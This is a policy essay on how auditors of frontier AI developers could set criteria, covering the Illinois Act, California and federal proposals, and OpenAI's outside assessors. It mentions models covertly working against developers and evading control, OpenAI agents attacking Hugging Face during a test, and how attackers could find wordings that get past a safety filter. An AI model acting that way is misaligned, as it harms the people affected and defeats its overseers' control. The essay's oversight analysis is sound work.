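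The auditor therefore has two sets of criteria, the duties in the Act and the developer's own promises. She must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations", but the Act defines neither phrase. She must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but the Act names no criteria for this assessment. She must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these govern how she gathers evidence, not how good the controls must be.

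*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes this part of the audit as an assessment of internal controls for compliance. That would place it in COSO's compliance category, which the SEC left out of Section 404. An auditor could use COSO's components and principles but would need her own measure of a serious deficiency.

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits in its law on frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. One, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These criteria concern the auditor's expertise and independence. Each applicant proposes its own metrics and methods for judging developers,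 and no developer has to hire a designated organization. The other, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. It also bars auditors from auditing a company in which they have an interest that would impair their objectivity, according to the bill summary reproduced by CalMatters.

An earlier version of California's SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state develop standards for assessing AI systems and models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a draft in which an audit could mean an assessment under an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law has neither provision.

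In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a developer with undemanding controls could pass easily. The accord sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves.

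OpenAI began to carry out its pledge in November 2026 by naming four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will run separate assessments of alignment, meaning whether models do what they should, and of monitoring.
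- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than to an audit.

OpenAI said no standards exist for such embedded evaluations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors may find important faults, but without criteria they can't attest that the company's process is effective.

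*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that the third draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their own frameworks. The company would supply both the criteria and the assessor. By then, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to having outsiders conduct such reviews.

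A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than any of these. Introduced in July 2026, it would set national requirements for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would also move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. In September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, still hoped for a committee hearing in November.

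### The developer, a private body or a regulator

A developer's own safety framework is the easiest source of criteria to use, because it already exists and the developer understands its models. California relied on that expertise in its 2025 law on frontier developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their risk management while giving government the power to verify their claims. The paper lists how much detail frameworks should contain among the choices California still has to make.

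Detail matters because a compliance audit favours developers that make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will spend 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards before each release, and they spend 180. The auditor must report a deviation. A second developer promises "appropriate testing", has its experts spend 20 hours, and complies. Illinois also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to remove the number. Under the SEC's 2003 rules, management could not have evaluated its controls against criteria it had written itself.

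A common framework from a private body would let readers compare developers. The companies that signed the accord could write one, but they would be setting the standard for their own audits. COSO's sponsors at least included auditors as well as finance executives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Its contributors came from more than two dozen organisations, none of them a frontier developer. They included METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now assess OpenAI, so people who would do the audits helped to shape the proposal, much as accountants helped to shape COSO's framework.

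The AICPA, one of COSO's sponsors, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, offer a combination of SOC 2, an established examination of service companies' controls, and quarterly technical tests of agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a promising step, though she has a commercial interest because she runs a firm that sells AI assurance. The combination might suit a business that buys AI agents, but it would need many additions before an auditor could use it to judge a decision to train or release a frontier model.

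A regulator could set the same limits for every developer. But the regulator may know less about the models than the developers do, and its priorities can change with an election, as NIST's have. The FRONTIER Act's drafters set no limits and would instead have verifiers judge whether a developer's framework is adequate to hold catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X. Without a measure of "acceptable", two verifiers could read the same framework and disagree. The newsletter raises a different concern, that the government will license too few verifiers and new developers will wait months for one.

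The best arrangement would probably divide the work of writing criteria much as Section 404 does. A regulator would define the objective and the failure that matters, as the SEC did. A private body with developers, auditors and outside safety researchers on its board would write the common requirements and specify the evidence needed for each. The developer would add technical commitments that fit its models and would also have to meet any common minimum.

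### Fixing the objective

Whoever drafts the criteria has to decide whether the auditor will judge compliance or adequacy. *Third-party compliance reviews* defines a compliance review as an outsider's assessment of whether a company follows its safety framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are enough to deal with the risks. A developer that promises to test for hacking ability once a year, and does so, passes a compliance review, but it should fail an adequacy review if it releases a more capable model every two months.

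The FRONTIER Act would require annual compliance audits of large developers. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. An auditor can begin with compliance, since she can check it against written promises, but she should put the word "compliance" in her report's title so that readers don't take a favourable result to mean that the safeguards are good enough.

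An objective for a compliance audit could read: *the developer has reasonable assurance that it will not release a model, or let its own staff and systems use one, without the safeguards its framework requires for that model's capabilities.* This leaves out most of what a developer does, such as protecting customers' data or avoiding biased answers, just as ICFR leaves out factory safety. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, has made a similar criticism of industry proposals, which mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to a paper described in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The criticism is fair, but a narrow objective that auditors can test is more useful than a broad one they can't. Other audits could cover the other harms.

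The objective has to include the developer's own use of its models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. Criteria that applied only to released products would not have covered this failure.

The audit should also cover the whole year, not a single date as under Section 404. If an unreleased model leaks in June, the developer can't undo the leak by improving its security in December.

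### Defining the failure that matters

In finance, accounting principles determine the right answer, and materiality determines how large an error must be to matter. Illinois has set something like a materiality threshold for AI by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, serious criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

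These figures measure the harm but not its likelihood, and an auditor can't work backwards from them as she would from a balance sheet. Suppose a developer estimates the chance of such an incident at 1 in 10,000 a year and the auditor estimates it at 1 in 500. Ten years without an incident would not show which estimate was right, as with the residual risk of a misstatement.

The criteria therefore need a failure that the auditor can observe earlier. The objective suggests one: a model has passed a capability threshold, and people or other systems can use it without the safeguards that the framework requires. To recognise this failure, she needs two things:

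- **A test protocol in place of accounting principles.** It specifies which tasks the developer gives the model, what tools and how much time the model gets, and who marks the results. The auditor can then have someone repeat the test and see whether the developer's score was right.
- **Limits in place of materiality.** One limit is the score above which the model needs stronger safeguards. Another is how well those safeguards have to work.

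Capability thresholds and test protocols are both weaker than what they replace in a financial audit. An independent board writes the accounting rules, whereas Illinois lets each developer define its own capability thresholds. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, since a model may fail a task with poor instructions and complete it with better ones.

Limits on safeguards need particular care because attackers do not choose their requests at random. Suppose the framework requires a filter to block at least 99 percent of requests for help in attacking a power station. If the auditor tries 230 randomly chosen requests and the filter blocks them all, she can be 90 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent would get through. But if 0.9 percent of possible wordings get through, an attacker who tries 300 of them has about a 93 percent chance of finding one that works, which he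 can reuse until someone notices. A better limit would specify how much effort the filter must withstand, for example that five experienced testers working 40 hours each do not get usable help from the model.

### Two commitments, from wording to deviation

A hypothetical developer's safety framework contains two commitments modelled on the Illinois Act. The first sets deadlines, requiring the company to review the framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The second depends on judgement, requiring the company to review the adequacy of its safeguards before it releases a frontier model or uses one extensively itself. An auditor could turn these commitments into criteria as follows.

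| | Yearly review and publication | Adequacy of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Management reviews the whole framework within 12 months of the last review. It publishes every material change, with reasons, within 30 days of approving it. | Before release or extensive internal use, a named officer concludes in writing that the safeguards are adequate for each threshold the model may have crossed. The reasons deal with all the test results. |
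| Items to test | Every review and every change during the year | Every new or substantially modified model that the company released or used extensively during the year |
| Evidence | Review papers, approval minutes, dated copies of the public web page, instructions to staff | Usage and billing logs, test results, the officer's signed decision, interviews, a second opinion from outside experts |
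| Deviation | A late review, or a change that the company published late, without reasons or not at all | No decision, a decision dated after release, tests on a different version, a contrary result that the officer ignored, or a conclusion that the outside experts reject |

Auditors could disagree even about the commitment with dates, because the Act's wording is ambiguous. "At least once per year" could mean every calendar year or every twelve months. A company that reviews its framework in January 2028 and again in December 2029 meets the first reading despite a gap of 23 months. The 30 days could also start when the board approves a change or when the change takes effect. If the board approves a change on 3 March, the change takes effect on 17 March, and the company publishes it on 10 April, publication comes 38 days after approval but only 24 days after the effective date. The criterion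 in the table settles both points.

"Material" also needs a definition. The criteria could treat any change to a threshold, a test, a safeguard or the person who decides as material. Correcting a spelling would not be material, but changing "we will test every model" to "we will test every major model" would be, because it lets the company skip some tests.

A company's safety framework may change only a few times a year, so the auditor can examine every change and has no sampling risk. The larger danger is that the company changes its practice without updating the framework. Suppose the framework still commits the company to two weeks of outside testing, but in May a manager told staff to allow only one. The auditor will find this only if she compares the framework with staff instructions and the dates of actual tests. She should report both that the company broke its testing commitment and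 that it changed its practice without publishing the change.

To test the commitment on adequacy, the auditor first needs a complete list of models. She shouldn't take it from the safety team, which may not know about models that engineers began using on their own. She can compile the list from billing records and computer logs and then ask for the decision on each model. If she finds six models but only five decisions, and the sixth model wrote a large share of the company's code for three months without a review of its safeguards, she has found a deviation.

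An auditor can also decide some cases by checking dates. Suppose the officer approved a model on 4 May and the company released it on 6 May. The safety tests used a version from 20 April, but engineers continued to train the model until 2 May, so the company has not tested the model it released. It may argue that the extra training made no difference, but it would need evidence from before the release.

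Suppose the tests covered the right version, and one of the five outside testers got past the filter after 31 hours. The officer wrote that the safeguards were still adequate because a monitoring team would probably catch such a user within a day. Another officer might have delayed the release. The auditor can only ask whether the officer's conclusion is reasonable, as with a bank's estimate of loan losses.

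She could give the file to three outside experts, without the officer's conclusion, and record a deviation if at least two consider the safeguards inadequate. If each expert wrongly rejects a sound decision 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, two or more of them will do so only 2.8 percent of the time:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The panel's independence is doubtful because the field is small and many of its experts have worked together. The panel also can't prove that the safeguards are adequate. It is still useful because the company has to persuade people who didn't make the original judgement, and the auditor has a rule for what happens if they aren't persuaded.

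### Evidence the developer may not want to give

Evidence for the commitment on adequacy includes interviews, because a written decision may omit an engineer's objection. Under the terms Apollo Research described, if OpenAI employees approach the assessors without prior approval, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that no assessor has access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

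The Illinois Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for her work, but lets the developer restrict copying and note-taking. The access provision mentions materials but not people, so the audit criteria should specify interviews with staff whom the auditor chooses, without a manager present. They should also specify what happens if the developer refuses. In an audit of ICFR, an auditor who can't obtain enough evidence must withdraw or state that she has no opinion. The same rule would suit AI audits, because otherwise a developer could improve its result by withholding the worst evidence.

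The amount of evidence is also a problem. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. An auditor who works this way should disclose it and check a sample of the agents' findings herself. If the agents marked 5,000 conversations as harmless, she could read 60 of them at random, as she would test 60 payments.

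### When a deviation becomes an adverse conclusion

Every developer will have some deviations, so the auditor needs a rule for deciding which ones prevent a favourable report. The auditor could adapt the definition of a material weakness and treat a deviation as material if, alone or together with others, it creates a reasonable possibility that the developer will release or use a model without the safeguards its framework requires and will not find out in time to prevent harm.

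By this rule, publishing a change eight days late is a minor deviation if the company was open about it and nothing else went wrong. Releasing an untested version is material even if later tests show the model was harmless, because the same process would have let a dangerous model through. The engineers' unreviewed model is probably material too. The case in which a tester got past the filter is harder. If the three experts reject the officer's conclusion, the company has released a model with inadequate safeguards, and the deviation is material whether or not anyone has misused the model.

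Small deviations can also add up. Suppose the company held its yearly review two months late, tested one model with an old protocol, and left a post on its monitoring team empty for a quarter. The auditor might call each of these minor, but if all three happened in the same quarter, nobody may have been able to notice a new danger, so she should consider them together.

Illinois requires the auditor to describe each material deviation and the reasons for it, as well as give a verdict. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Readers can then judge a particular lapse for themselves, which is some of what Leech and Gupta wanted in finance. They will learn less if the developer redacts important details as trade secrets, which the Act allows, although the developer must generally describe and justify each redaction.

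The rule has one large gap, because a developer that promises little can't deviate much. An auditor of compliance can object if the framework omits one of the ten subjects in the Act, but the Act only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. Until someone sets minimum limits, the auditor should at least report which commitments were too vague to test. Readers could then distinguish a developer with twelve testable commitments from one with two, even if neither had a material deviation.

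### Public comment and planned revision

Draft criteria need comments from people who will not pay for or perform the audits. California will require its working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must also consult consumer, labour and civil-society groups "as appropriate". The paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology warns of capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, and of rules that protect established companies from new competitors. A drafting body could reduce both risks by publishing every comment and explaining why it accepted or rejected the main ones, which the SEC never required COSO to do.

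The exact requests that auditors use to test a filter have to stay private. If the body published them, developers could train their models to refuse those requests, and attackers would learn which ones to avoid. The public criteria could state the kind of test, the effort and the limit, while the auditors keep the requests to themselves and change them regularly.

The criteria need rules about when a revised limit takes effect, because a developer may be tempted to loosen a limit that it is about to exceed. Under the Illinois Act, a developer has 30 days to publish a material change. It could raise a capability threshold on 1 June, release a model on 3 June that would have crossed the old one, and publish the change on 30 June. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of the release, but the summary might not mention the old threshold. The criteria could close this gap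 by applying a looser limit only to models whose testing begins after the developer has published the change. A stricter limit could apply at once.

### The objection that criteria will go out of date

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, argues against "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place", because the technology changes faster than any law. It prefers one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, with competing verifiers who improve their own methods and lose their licences if their work proves unreliable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* also warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

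Test protocols will probably go out of date faster than other criteria. If a new model correctly answers every question in a test of hacking ability, the test no longer shows how capable the model is. The wording of an objective, the definition of a failure and the rule about who must sign a decision should last much longer. COSO's five components have survived since 1992, through the change from paper ledgers to software, because they did not depend on either. A body that drafts AI criteria could put test protocols in an annex and give each one an expiry date, perhaps twelve months ahead, or earlier if a model reaches the maximum score. When a protocol expired, the developer and the auditor would have to agree on a replacement before the next release.

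Competing verifiers would not remove the need for criteria. A developer can choose its verifier, and it has a reason to choose one whose methods produce favourable results. Revoking a verifier's licence would discourage this only if someone could show that its work was bad, and catastrophes should be too rare to provide that evidence. The government would therefore have to compare the verifier's work with criteria for good work.

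COSO's record gives some support for starting with general criteria and adding detail later, as COSO did in 2006 and 2013. But its general text was workable in the meantime only because accounting rules and regulators supplied the missing detail, and AI auditors have no such support. If Illinois's first audits begin in 2028 with only the Act and the developers' own frameworks, each audit firm will have to decide for itself what "substantially complied" means, and developers may then resist a common definition. Drafters of criteria should therefore define a material deviation and set the evidence requirements before the first audits, and can leave many of the technical limits for later.

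The complaint that criteria reward paperwork is also partly right. A developer could produce a signed and dated decision for every model and still have weak safeguards. ICFR auditors learned to ask whether the person who signed a cheque had looked at the invoice, and an AI auditor can ask whether the officer who signed a release understood the test results. The auditor can also have her own testers attack the safeguards without notice. These tests cost more than reading files, and a developer that pays for the audit has little reason to ask for them, so a drafter who wants them has to write them into the criteria.

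Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Investors can sell their shares when a company discloses a material weakness, but a hospital or city that might suffer from an AI-assisted attack can't protect itself that way. *Third-party compliance reviews* therefore lists, among its practical questions, how a finding of noncompliance should affect a company's decisions to develop or deploy a model. A framework could answer this in advance, for example by barring the company from releasing a new frontier model after a material deviation until the auditor has tested the fix.
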